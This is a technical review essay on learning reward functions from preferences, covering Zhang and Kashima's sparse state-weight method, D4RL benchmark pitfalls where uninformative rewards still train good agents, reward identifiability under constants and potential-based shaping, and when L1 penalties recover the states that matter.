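A developer would probably not want state weights if they made the reward function much worse. To check whether they did, Zhang and Kashima compared agents trained on their learned rewards with agents trained on two other kinds of reward. One is the plain Bradley-Terry reward of Christiano and colleagues, which has no state weights, and the other is T-REX, which learns from rankings of whole trajectories.

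The table gives the average true return and its standard error over five runs. The letters m and e stand for the medium and expert datasets. The last column divides the difference between the first two methods by the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published figures.

| Task | State weights | Plain Bradley-Terry | T-REX | Lead over plain, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
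| BeamRider | 4438 ± 797 | 4681 ± 950 | 305 ± 129 | −0.2 |
| Enduro | 915 ± 167 | 628 ± 136 | 57 ± 32 | 1.3 |
| Hero | 4398 ± 2046 | 1044 ± 543 | 770 ± 422 | 1.6 |
| Pong | −19.9 ± 0.7 | −19.9 ± 1.0 | −20.9 ± 0.04 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest | 108 ± 49 | 156 ± 34 | 51 ± 26 | −0.8 |
| Alien | 164 ± 67 | 166 ± 33 | 317 ± 77 | 0.0 |
| Boxing | 21 ± 14 | −9 ± 5 | −8 ± 3 | 2.1 |
| Assault | 133 ± 57 | 84 ± 44 | 127 ± 89 | 0.7 |
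| BattleZone | 4727 ± 1733 | 4175 ± 859 | 4195 ± 1655 | 0.3 |
| Hopper-m | 1589 ± 127 | 1730 ± 17 | 1731 ± 41 | −1.1 |
| Hopper-e | 3604 ± 8 | 3515 ± 38 | 3578 ± 26 | 2.3 |
| Walker2d-m | 3404 ± 55 | 3426 ± 60 | 3271 ± 42 | −0.3 |
| Walker2d-e | 4964 ± 6 | 4971 ± 8 | 3978 ± 893 | −0.7 |
| Ant-m | 3111 ± 116 | 3287 ± 112 | 3441 ± 169 | −1.1 |
| Ant-e | 5208 ± 104 | 4952 ± 172 | 4942 ± 155 | 1.3 |
| Halfcheetah-m | 5374 ± 29 | 5124 ± 17 | 5247 ± 11 | 7.4 |
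| Halfcheetah-e | 11300 ± 148 | 11252 ± 176 | 11493 ± 21 | 0.2 |

Zhang and Kashima count nine wins over the plain reward, but their figures show ten. They leave out a small lead on Halfcheetah-e, where T-REX did best. Most of the differences could easily be due to chance. With five runs per method, a lead has to be about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The lead on Halfcheetah-m is far above that threshold, those on Hopper-e and Boxing are close to it, and none of the losses is close.

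"No significant performance loss" is therefore a fair description, but the experiment could have missed large losses. On BeamRider, the standard error of the difference is about 1,240 points, roughly a quarter of the plain reward's score, so a method with a true loss of a third of the score could easily have produced these results.

Several of the Atari scores are too low to be much evidence about the rewards. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so an average of −19.9 means losing by about 21 to 1. All three methods failed at Pong, so the differences between their scores there matter little. The scores for games such as Seaquest and Alien would be easier to interpret alongside those of random play or an agent trained on the true reward under the same conditions, but Zhang and Kashima report neither.

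The figures don't really support their suggestion that the method may do worse when the true reward is dense, meaning that most steps earn some. Chance alone could explain the four losses they point to, on Seaquest, Hopper-m, Walker2d-e and Ant-m. Dense rewards would be a natural weakness for a method that assumes few states matter, but all eight robot datasets have them, and the weighted model had the higher average on four. On Hopper and Ant, it scored lower with the medium data and higher with the expert data, although the true reward is the same in both. The loss on Walker2d-e is 7 points out of almost 5,000.

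### Good scores from wrong rewards

Another problem with the robot scores is that an agent can do well on some D4RL datasets even if its reward function is useless. This affects many studies that use D4RL.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in the data with either zero or the dataset's average reward, and trained agents as usual. These are their results on the four datasets that Zhang and Kashima also used.

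| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah-m | 4096 | 3984 | 3898 | −286 |
| Halfcheetah-e | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper-m | 1152 | 1193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper-e | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |

On three of the four, the average reward did slightly better than the true one.

Advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm behind these results, can produce a good agent even when every reward is zero. It copies the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(A/β), where A is how much better things went after the action than they usually go from that state, and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, A is always zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1. The algorithm then copies all the actions equally, which is behavioural cloning. If the recordings come from a good agent, the copy can also be good.

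Even a constant reward can carry some information. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward gives higher returns to trajectories in which it stays up longer. The agent therefore learns to avoid falling, although the reward has no term for it.

Shin and colleagues conclude that expert data often lead to expert performance without an informative reward. Their results on expert data are an odd example of this, since all the agents, including those given the true reward, scored far below the ones trained on medium data. By contrast, Zhang and Kashima's agents scored over 11,000 on Halfcheetah-e.

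Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained around 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, and many of these agents received rewards that were zero, random, or the true reward with its sign flipped. On the expert datasets for Walker2d and Halfcheetah, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards. They attribute this partly to pessimism, which means that offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences aren't in the data. This keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which is enough if nearly all of that behaviour is good.

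Results on the medium datasets are less clear-cut. Conservative Q-learning is an algorithm that gives low value estimates to actions missing from the data. Replacing the true reward with zero cut its score from 81 to 2 on Walker2d-m and from 57 to 43 on Halfcheetah-m, on a scale where expert play is about 100. Other algorithms did well on Walker2d-m even with wrong rewards. Whether a score reflects the quality of the reward therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

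Zhang and Kashima trained their robots with behaviour-regularised actor-critic, an algorithm that penalises the agent for departing from the recorded behaviour. Neither study tested this algorithm, but Li and colleagues list this kind of penalty among the forms of pessimism, so it probably has the same effect. The high returns on the expert datasets are therefore weak evidence that the learned rewards are accurate. The result on Halfcheetah-m is more interesting, because it is the one clear win and comes from a dataset where the true reward made a difference for at least one algorithm. But it is evidence only about the quality of the reward function, since a model could get that score with weights that mark the wrong states.

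The deletion test avoids this problem because behavioural cloning doesn't use rewards. The Atari results might also avoid it, though neither study tried image-based games.

Li and colleagues recommend training agents on wrong rewards as a routine control. Zhang and Kashima could have included agents trained with zero reward in their results, and only outperforming those agents would count in favour of a learned reward. Shin and colleagues instead selected datasets on which trivial rewards greatly reduce performance, mainly those with random or very varied behaviour, such as a robot wandering through a maze. They selected none of the eight robot datasets above, although they didn't test Walker2d or Ant. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite this problem as their reason for using robot-arm tasks from another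 benchmark, Meta-World.

Although Zhang and Kashima released their code, no independent group appears to have repeated their experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the study, but nobody appears to have since used the weights to explain or debug a reward function, or tried the method on human judgements.

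## Penalising rewards when preferences fit many reward functions

A penalty on the state weights affects the rewards only indirectly, and training can avoid it by shrinking w(s) while θ or φ(s) grows. Penalising R(s) itself prevents this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, did so more than twenty years before Zhang and Kashima, but their purpose was to choose among the many reward functions that fitted their data equally well. Preferences also fit many reward functions, so a learned reward may be sparse because of the penalty rather than because of the judge's preferences.

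Ng and Russell start from an expert's behaviour instead of comparisons. They assume that the expert's policy is optimal and look for a reward function that would make it so. Many reward functions always fit, including a reward of zero in every state, which makes every policy optimal. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give another example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

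With a finite number of states, Ng and Russell can write down exactly which reward functions fit. Let R be the list of all the states' rewards, a₁ the expert's action, and P_a the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

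(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values, meaning the discounted return from each state if the agent keeps acting like the expert. The condition therefore says that the expert's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

The condition is linear in R, so linear programming can search all the rewards that satisfy it. Ng and Russell maximise the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, cap the size of every reward, and subtract λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. As λ grows, fewer states have a nonzero reward. The Gradient's introduction to the method, *Learning from humans*, shows one of their examples, in which the true reward function rewards a single state and the estimate becomes simpler as λ increases.

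The L1 penalty in this method chooses between rewards that explain the same behaviour, so a sparse result isn't evidence that the expert cares about only a few states. The method also doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward explains the behaviour when the transition probabilities are estimates. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out this problem and proposes a different L1-penalised method, which did better than the linear programme at making the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities.

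### Adding a constant to every reward

Preference comparisons and demonstrations leave different aspects of the reward function undetermined. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect a comparison between segments of equal length, so no number of such comparisons can show whether an ordinary moment is worth 1, 0 or −1. If the objective penalises the rewards, the penalty determines which value is learned.

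Suppose ten states appear equally often and have rewards of 1 (seven times), 3, 3 and −5.

| Constant subtracted | Seven ordinary states | Two good states | One bad state | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | −5 | 18 | 50 |
| 1, the median | 0 | 2 | −6 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.8, the mean | 0.2 | 2.2 | −5.8 | 11.6 | 43.6 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when the constant is the median reward, which is 1. Raising the constant slightly moves it away from eight of the rewards and towards two, while lowering it slightly moves it away from nine and towards one. The ridge penalty is lowest when the constant is the mean, which leaves no zeros.

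Soft thresholding produces zeros by fitting the data less closely. The shift to the median produces seven zeros without worsening the fit, because all three rows of the table predict the same answer to every equal-length comparison. It will also produce zeros without worsening the fit whenever one reward value accounts for more than half the steps in the data. A judge who enjoys every ordinary moment gives the same answers as one who is indifferent to ordinary moments, and with an L1 penalty the learned reward for those moments is zero in both cases.

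Zhang and Kashima penalise w(s) rather than R(s), but a state with zero weight also has zero reward, so the constant still determines how many weights can be zero. The constant also makes the idea of a dense reward less clear, because a task with a reward of 1 at almost every step is dense, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it sparse. They suspected that dense rewards caused some of their method's losses.

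### When episodes can end early

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length, but it may if episodes can end early.

Suppose a robot can walk carefully for ten steps and earn 1 on each, or lunge and earn 3 on each of two steps before it falls and the episode ends. The careful walk returns 10 and the lunge 6. Subtracting the median of 1 from each step's reward makes the returns 0 and 4, so the lunge becomes the better policy. Subtracting the mean of 0.8 makes them 2 and 4.4, and subtracting any constant above 0.5 also reverses the order.

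*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes the opposite case, a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward for each step is shifted to +1, the best policy is never to reach the goal. In grid-world experiments of this kind, with both simulated and human preferences, the standard summed-reward model performed "catastrophically poorly" unless the researchers corrected for the problem. They suggest this is partly why researchers often make every episode the same length.

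In Hopper, the robot receives a reward of 1 for staying up at nearly every step. An L1 penalty on R(s) would tend to remove this reward, and with it much of the robot's incentive not to fall.

Comparisons between segments of different lengths would reveal the constant. If A has ten steps and B has two, adding c to every reward changes R(A) − R(B) by 8c. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this more generally for an unlimited number of answers about segments of every length. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. If the judge never makes a mistake, a narrow preference and a strong one produce the same answer, so the answers give less information about the sizes of the rewards, but they still determine which rewards are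 zero.

The result depends on very flexible comparisons, including a single step against an empty segment, which would mean asking a person whether a moment is better than nothing. Skalse and colleagues leave segments with a minimum and maximum length to future work. People also often neglect duration in retrospect, and a judge who did so would give misleading information about the constant.

### Moving reward between steps

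Rewards can also differ in when they arrive. Potential-based shaping is a way of moving reward earlier or later without changing the best policy. It uses a potential h(s), which can be any number for each state, except that it must be zero in states that end the episode. The new reward for moving from s to s′ is

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that this change to the rewards never affects which policies are optimal. They also show that any other change, apart from rescalings familiar from utility theory, may affect which policies are optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

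With γ = 1, the potentials in the middle of a segment cancel, and the return changes by h(last state) − h(first state). For a complete episode, the final potential is zero, so shaping lowers each episode's return by the potential of its first state.

This explains why a constant shift is safe in a task that never ends but can be unsafe in one that does. If the task never ends, a potential of −100 in every state with γ = 0.99 adds a constant −99 + 100 = 1 to the reward at each step. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, so the last step gains 100 instead of 1. The larger final reward makes up for the added rewards the agent would have collected by carrying on, and a plain constant shift doesn't include it.

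If the judge compares segments by their total reward, the answers can usually reveal shaping. Shaping changes R(A) − R(B) unless the potential changes by the same amount from start to end in both segments. Comparisons of complete episodes can't reveal shaping if every starting state has the same potential, because it then adds the same amount to every return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for Bradley-Terry answers about complete trajectories, this kind of shaping is the only ambiguity left in the rewards for transitions an agent can reach.

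### A judge who goes by regret

The regret model of preference reverses much of this. It assumes that people compare segments by how much worse they are than the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest return an agent can still achieve from state s. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

regret(A) = V*(first state) − [R(A) + V*(last state)].

The probability of preferring A is then the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A). In the grid with −1 per step, suppose both segments start five steps from the goal and last two steps. One moves towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other moves away and ends seven steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a return of −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the regret model gives the first 0.98.

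Shaping doesn't affect regret, because it lowers V*(s) by h(s) and changes the segment's return by the difference in potentials, and these changes cancel. But adding a constant to the reward changes the regrets if it changes which actions are best.

| Change to the rewards | Can equal-length segments detect it if the judge adds up rewards? | Can they if the judge goes by regret? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, when all episodes have the same length | No | No |
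| A constant that changes the best policy | No | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | Usually | No |

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited answers from a judge who compares behaviour by regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. In an experiment, crowd workers compared short drives of a delivery van on a grid, and the researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who understood the task. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed rewards did, and agents trained on the rewards it learned tended to do better. But the participants had first driven the van and learned how much money each event was worth. The model assumes that a judge can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely when someone watches an unfamiliar game.

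If people do judge by regret, sparsity could have another source. A segment's negative regret is the sum of its steps' advantages, where an action's advantage is zero if it is optimal and negative if it is a mistake. Someone who judges by regret therefore gives the same answers as someone who adds up rewards equal to those advantages. A standard reward model fitted to these answers would learn the advantages plus some constant, if it can take actions into account. Almost every step of an expert demonstration would then have the same reward, and an L1 penalty would set that reward to zero, even if the judge's own reward function gives a reward at every step.

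### A corridor of four steps

An agent stands at one end of a corridor, four steps from a goal at the other end. It can step forward or back, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or runs out of time. One reward function gives 4 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, so walking straight there produces the rewards (0, 0, 0, 4).

Let γ = 1, and let the potential be how many steps the agent is from the start, or zero once the episode has ended. The reward for each of the first three steps forward rises by 1, and the reward for the last step changes from 4 to 4 − 3 = 1, so a direct walk now earns (1, 1, 1, 1). A step back subtracts 1, and running out of time subtracts whatever the agent had collected, so every complete episode has the same return as before.

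| Rewards on a direct walk | Return | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Sum of log(1 + \|r\|) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.61 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both versions. However a return of 4 is divided among the steps, the absolute rewards sum to 4 if no reward is negative, and to more than 4 otherwise. The ridge penalty is lower for the spread version. The logarithmic penalty is lower for the concentrated version because its curve flattens as rewards grow, so the penalty on one reward of 4 is much smaller than the total penalty on four rewards of 1.

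The tie also depends on which steps the penalty covers. If it counts every possible forward and backward step once, the spread version's L1 penalty rises to 7, because three backward steps each have a reward of −1. The concentrated version's penalty stays at 4.

Shaping allows a third version, in which success earns 0 and failure earns −4. The potential is 4 everywhere until the episode ends. A direct walk then earns (0, 0, 0, 0), and a walk that runs out of time earns −4 on its last step. Every return is 4 lower, so the ranking of complete episodes is the same. If the data contain only successful walks, this version has an L1 penalty of zero, and it gives no reward for reaching the goal.

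A judge who adds up rewards could tell the first two versions apart by comparing the first half of a walk with the second. This judge would prefer the second half with probability 0.5 under the spread version and 0.98 under the concentrated version. A judge who uses regret would call the halves a tie under both versions, since neither half contains a mistake.

The running robots' speed reward has the same structure as the spread version. Adding up speed over a run gives the distance covered, so apart from the effort penalty, a run earns the same return if all the reward comes at the end. Preferences between short segments could also distinguish these two rewards, but preferences between complete runs of equal length could not.

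Researchers sometimes switch penalties for convenience, without discussing how that changes the reward they select. In *SQIL*, a method for imitating demonstrations, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) start with a penalty on the absolute size of the rewards implied by the agent's policy, which they call a sparsity prior. They then square the rewards to make the penalty smoothly differentiable. In the corridor, the absolute penalty is the same whether the reward is concentrated or spread out, but the squared penalty is four times smaller when it is spread out. Their final algorithm gives a reward of 1 for every demonstrated action and 0 for all other behaviour. This is sparse compared with everything an agent might do, but every step within the demonstrations is rewarded.

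### Sparsifying a reward after training

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use shaping to make a finished reward function easier to read. They keep the learned reward fixed and train a potential, usually a neural network, by gradient descent to minimise the average of |r′| or log(1 + |r′|), where r′ is the shaped reward. The method only requires computing the original reward for a given transition, so it works however that reward was obtained. They also try smoothness costs, based on the absolute difference between consecutive rewards or its logarithm.

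They first tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where they knew the true reward. In one task, a single corner square had a reward of 1. In another, the reward favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised each reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random potentials. The method recovered a reward close to the original in each case, and L1 and the logarithm gave similar results. The penalty in these tests covered every possible transition, which is what makes L1 favour the concentrated reward in the corridor example.

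The results were worse for learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on the same grid tasks from either simulated preferences or demonstrations. After preprocessing, the rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy, although the goal tended to stand out somewhat more. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true ones.

The method helped more in mountain car, a standard control task with continuous states. Jenner and Gleave learned one reward from preferences based on the true reward, and another from preferences based on a shaped version of it, because people may already reward progress towards a goal. Preprocessing made plots of the reward over five expert episodes clearly simpler, especially for the shaped version. Sparsity penalties worked better than smoothness penalties. On hand-made shaped rewards the method removed nearly all the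 shaping, so the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors, which is useful information for a developer looking for faults.

On the most complicated of those hand-made rewards, L1 did worse than the logarithm. Judging from the corridor example, this may be because the penalty in mountain car covered only sampled transitions. If most of those transitions make progress, L1 does little to concentrate the reward in one place.

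Jenner and Gleave judged the results from the plots, so we don't yet know whether the simplified rewards help people find mistakes. They also warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn even though it preserves the optimal policy. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the version a developer inspected.

Unlike penalising rewards during training, sparsifying afterwards can't damage the reward that the agent uses. But the simplified reward may no longer predict the judge's answers. If a judge who adds up rewards is indifferent between the two halves of the corridor walk, (1, 1, 1, 1) fits that answer but (0, 0, 0, 4) doesn't, even though the two are equivalent for training an agent. Jenner and Gleave recommend minimising several cost functions and showing the user all the resulting rewards, which at least makes it obvious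 that each is one choice among many.

### Zeros in the chosen reward

A claim that few states matter can therefore describe the reward function that the penalty selected rather than the judge. In the ten-state example, enough suitable comparisons would show that seven states are worth the same, two are worth 2 more, and one is worth 6 less, as in every row of the table. They would not show that the seven states are worth nothing, so the same answers fit both "only three states matter" and "all ten states matter, seven of them equally".

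In the corridor, a successful walk has four rewarded steps, one or none, depending on the version. Rankings of complete episodes alone can't rule out any of these versions. A penalty on state weights doesn't avoid the problem, because a weight of zero means that the state's reward is zero, and the data may not determine whether it is.

Recent work on identifiability is more open about the choice among reward functions that fit. Shehab and colleagues infer time-varying rewards from a policy. Almost any assignment of values to states and times yields some reward function that explains the policy, so they prefer the one that changes least often and give an algorithm that finds it exactly. They justify this preference by prior knowledge about the task and by readability, and note that the field has no consensus on how to choose. Skalse and colleagues instead describe the whole set of reward functions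 that fit a given kind of data, so a developer can check whether a conclusion holds for all of them.

To learn whether a judge is indifferent to ordinary moments, a developer needs comparisons in which the number of those moments varies, such as ten seconds of uneventful flight in BeamRider against two seconds.

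## How many comparisons sparsity can save

If only a few states have nonzero reward, a method that assumes this should need fewer comparisons to learn the reward function. The theory behind this covers linear models with fixed features. It applies directly to trajectories if every state has its own indicator feature, so that φ(s) has a 1 in the position for state s and zeros elsewhere. If every state weight is also set to 1, θ lists the reward of each state, and a segment's vector lists how many times the segment visits each state.

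Suppose there are four states, and trajectory A visits states 1, 2, 2, 4 while trajectory B visits states 2, 3, 3, 4. Their visit counts are (1, 2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 1), and the difference is x = (1, 1, −2, 0). If state 3 has a reward of −1 and the others have a reward of 0, then R(A) − R(B) = θᵀx = 2, and the judge prefers A with probability 0.88. A sparse θ means that few states have nonzero reward. Even then, comparing trajectories of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward.

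### The price of not knowing which states matter

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) calculates how much sparsity can help. The paper assumes that the features are known and fixed, the reward is linear in them, and the judge's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. It treats the comparisons as given, so only the answers are random, and limits the lengths of θ and of each difference x. It also assumes that at most k of the d entries of θ are non-zero.

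Yao and colleagues measure error as the squared mistake in the predicted difference between two returns, averaged over the n comparisons in the data. The minimax error is the error of the best possible method on the hardest θ that the assumptions allow. Earlier work had shown that it is of order d/n without sparsity, and they prove that sparsity lowers it to order (k/n) log(d/k). With d = 10,000 states, k = 10 of which carry reward, and n = 5,000 comparisons, these rates are 2 without sparsity and about 0.014 with it, using the natural log and leaving out constants.

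| Method | Order of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible without sparsity | d/n | 2 |
| Best possible with sparsity | (k/n) log(d/k) | 0.014 |
| L1 penalty, in general | √((k/n) log d) | 0.14 |
| L1 penalty, weakly correlated features | (k/n) log d | 0.018 |

At face value, an error of 2 means that predicted differences are typically off by 1.4, enough to turn an even choice into a prediction of 80%. With an error of 0.014, the prediction would be 53%. If the ten states that carry reward were known in advance, the error would be of order k/n, or 0.002. Having to find them multiplies this by log(d/k), which is about 7. This factor grows slowly with the number of states. With a million states instead of 10,000, the same accuracy would take about two-thirds more comparisons, whereas without sparsity it would take 100 times as many.

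The method that achieves the best rate fits every possible set of k states and keeps the best one. With these numbers there are nearly 3 × 10³³ sets, far too many to try, so the practical substitute is the L1 penalty. Yao and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty achieves the slower rate if its strength shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The faster rate requires a further condition on the features, roughly that no small group of them can reproduce another.

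Developers can't use these figures to decide how many comparisons to collect, because the constants are too large. If the limits on θ and x and the noise level all equal 1, the proven bound for the best-set method at 5,000 comparisons is about 18, nearly 1,300 times the value in the table. No estimate within those limits can have an error above 4, so the bound is uninformative.

The number of comparisons can also overstate how much information the data contain. Zhang and Kashima's 5,000 pairs came from 750 segments. The differences between 750 count vectors span at most 749 directions, so comparing more pairs of the same segments reduces noise but can't test the rewards in any new direction.

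A model can also have a low average error without having found the important states. Suppose a state has a true reward of 1 and appears once in 1% of the comparisons, in only one of the two segments. A model that gives this state a reward of zero but gets everything else right has an average squared error of 0.01, below the 0.014 in the table. The goal of a maze could easily be this rare in the data.

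### Experiments with sparse rewards

In simulations with 100 features, Yao and colleagues found that an L1 penalty helped most when few features mattered and comparisons were scarce. They then trained reward models on human judgements of text, in one test keeping the language model Llama-3.2-1B fixed and training only a linear layer on its 2,048 output features. The L1 penalty improved the accuracy of predicted choices by at least 3% on two datasets, one of machine-written replies and one of human-written replies.

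With 800 comparisons, the fitted layers used 4.5% of the features on one dataset and 4.2% on the other. With 3,200 comparisons, they used 7.5% and 7.2%. The penalty strength was 0.5/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so it was half as large with 3,200 comparisons as with 800. The percentages therefore partly reflect the penalty and don't measure how many features people care about. The features also describe whole replies, so the percentages don't show that only a few words or moments mattered.

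The gains were smaller when the whole language model was trained and only its last layer was penalised. Across three models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, for example from 66.8% to 67.7% for Llama-3.2-1B on the machine-written replies. These figures use the best of 13 penalty strengths, apparently chosen by accuracy on the same test data, so this choice could account for part of the gain.

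### Why ridge needs more data

For a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the difference x. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compares the L1 and L2 (ridge) penalties for logistic regression. With L1, the number of examples needed to predict well grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, while with ridge it can grow linearly, even if just one feature matters.

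A ridge penalty doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. Rotating all the data would rotate the ridge solution to match and leave its predictions unchanged. In the rotated data, each coordinate is a blend of many states' visit counts, and a reward for one state becomes a reward for a blend. Ridge therefore doesn't favor rewards that depend on a single state over the far more numerous rewards that depend on blends, so it needs enough data to distinguish them all.

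Ng proves a worst-case result for every learning method whose predictions stay the same when the data is rotated, including logistic regression with no penalty. For each such method, at least one easy-looking problem requires a number of examples proportional to the number of features.

His experiments also show a large gap between L1 and ridge on ordinary simulated data. With 100 examples and one relevant feature out of 1,000, L1 had a very low error rate, while ridge's approached 50%, the same as guessing. L1 also did better when every feature mattered but each had half the effect of the one before. So the rewards don't have to be exactly zero in most states for an L1 penalty to help, as long as a few states account for most of the return.

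### States that occur together

The features in these experiments vary independently, or nearly so, but states in a trajectory don't. An agent reaches each state from the one before it, so neighbouring states usually appear in the same segments.

If two states always occur together and jointly add 2 to the return, they are identical predictors. The L1 penalty is then the same for rewards of (2, 0) and (1, 1), while ridge gives (1, 1). Both solutions make the same predictions on these data, but an agent trained on the reward may find a way to reach the first state without the second. It would then earn 2 if the rewards were (2, 0) and 1 if they were (1, 1).

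L1 can also prefer the wrong states. For example, suppose a door leads to two rooms, each worth 1, and the agent passes through it once on every visit to either room. The door's count is then the sum of the two rooms' counts, so a reward of 1 on the door alone gives the same returns as a reward of 1 on each room. L1 prefers to reward the door because that halves the penalty.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Door | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
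|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The first row is the truth, but the L1 penalty selects the second, which gives all the credit to the door. A ridge penalty selects the third. Someone who inspected the states chosen by L1 would conclude that the judge values the door.

*On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* gives a condition for the lasso to find the right set of states in linear regression. To check it, we predict each irrelevant state's count from the counts of the relevant states, then add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a state with a negative reward. Apart from borderline cases, the lasso finds the right set with enough data if this total is between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant state, and fails otherwise. For the door, the coefficients are 1 and 1, so the total is 2 and the condition fails.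 It would still fail if the agent sometimes walked through the door at random without entering a room, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

The outcome also depends on the signs of the rewards. If room 1 is worth 1 and room 2 is worth −1, the total for the door is 1 − 1 = 0, and L1 selects the two rooms. Giving the door a reward would add to the penalty, because the offsetting changes to the rooms' rewards wouldn't lower their total penalty.

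Even under good conditions, small rewards are hard to detect. *Honest variable selection in linear and logistic regression models* (2008) shows that L1 can recover coefficients as small as about 1/√n, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons would therefore roughly halve the smallest reward the method can reliably find.

### Breaking the ties

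The elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to L1, would keep both of the states that always occur together, so a developer could see that either could be responsible. Its effect on the door depends on the penalty strengths. If the rewards must fit the returns exactly, minimising λ₁ times the sum of their absolute values plus λ₂/2 times the sum of their squares gives each room a reward of (1 − λ₁/λ₂)/3 when λ₂ is larger than λ₁. Otherwise, the door gets all the credit, as with L1 alone.

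The elastic net shows that highly correlated features are tied, but not which of them matter. *Honest variable selection in linear and logistic regression models* finds that adding a ridge penalty makes the estimates unique and more stable when features are highly correlated. But the penalty helps only slightly in finding the right set of features, and too much of it can prevent selection altogether.

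Better comparisons can resolve the tie. In the door example, a developer could show the judge two segments that both pass through the door, so that its value cancels, with only one continuing into room 1. The judge chooses the segment that continues into room 1 with probability 0.73 if room 1 is worth 1, and with probability 0.5 if only the door has value. About 35 answers would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases.

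Random segments rarely provide such a test for neighbouring states. If a trajectory visits each of two neighbouring states once, 61 different 60-step segments contain at least one of them and 59 contain both, so only 3% separate the two. For 5-step segments the share is a third, though a judge may find clips that short hard to understand. A developer with a fixed collection of trajectories can still design such tests by choosing where to cut the segments and which ones to pair.

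Yao and colleagues give a strict version of their condition that could serve as a target. The counts are first scaled so that each state's squared difference averages 1. The average product of the differences for any two states must then be within 1/(32k) of zero, where k is the number of relevant states. For ten relevant states, that limit is about 0.003. Neighbouring states in random 60-step segments would have an average product of about 0.98, so random segments are far from meeting the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so L1 may work well even when it isn't met.

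### When the representation is learned

These guarantees don't carry over to Zhang and Kashima's method. Yao and colleagues keep φ fixed, which makes the penalised loss convex, so an algorithm can find its minimum. Zhang and Kashima learn φ, θ and the state weights together, so the loss is no longer convex and the weights can shrink while the other factors grow.

Giving each state its own indicator wouldn't work for the robots. The 750 segments contain 45,000 steps, and exact repeats are rare, so nearly every state would appear in only one segment. The 60 states in a segment would then always occur together, and an L1 penalty couldn't isolate the ones that mattered. Only the encoder can link similar states in different segments, and neither theory covers how well it does so.

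The L1 penalty on state weights also gives no guarantee against irrelevant inputs, such as sensor readings unrelated to the task. Ng's linear lower bound applies to neural networks trained by backpropagation if their starting weights favour no direction. It still applies when w(s) is penalised, because rotating the inputs and the first layer's weights together leaves every w(s), and therefore the penalty, unchanged.

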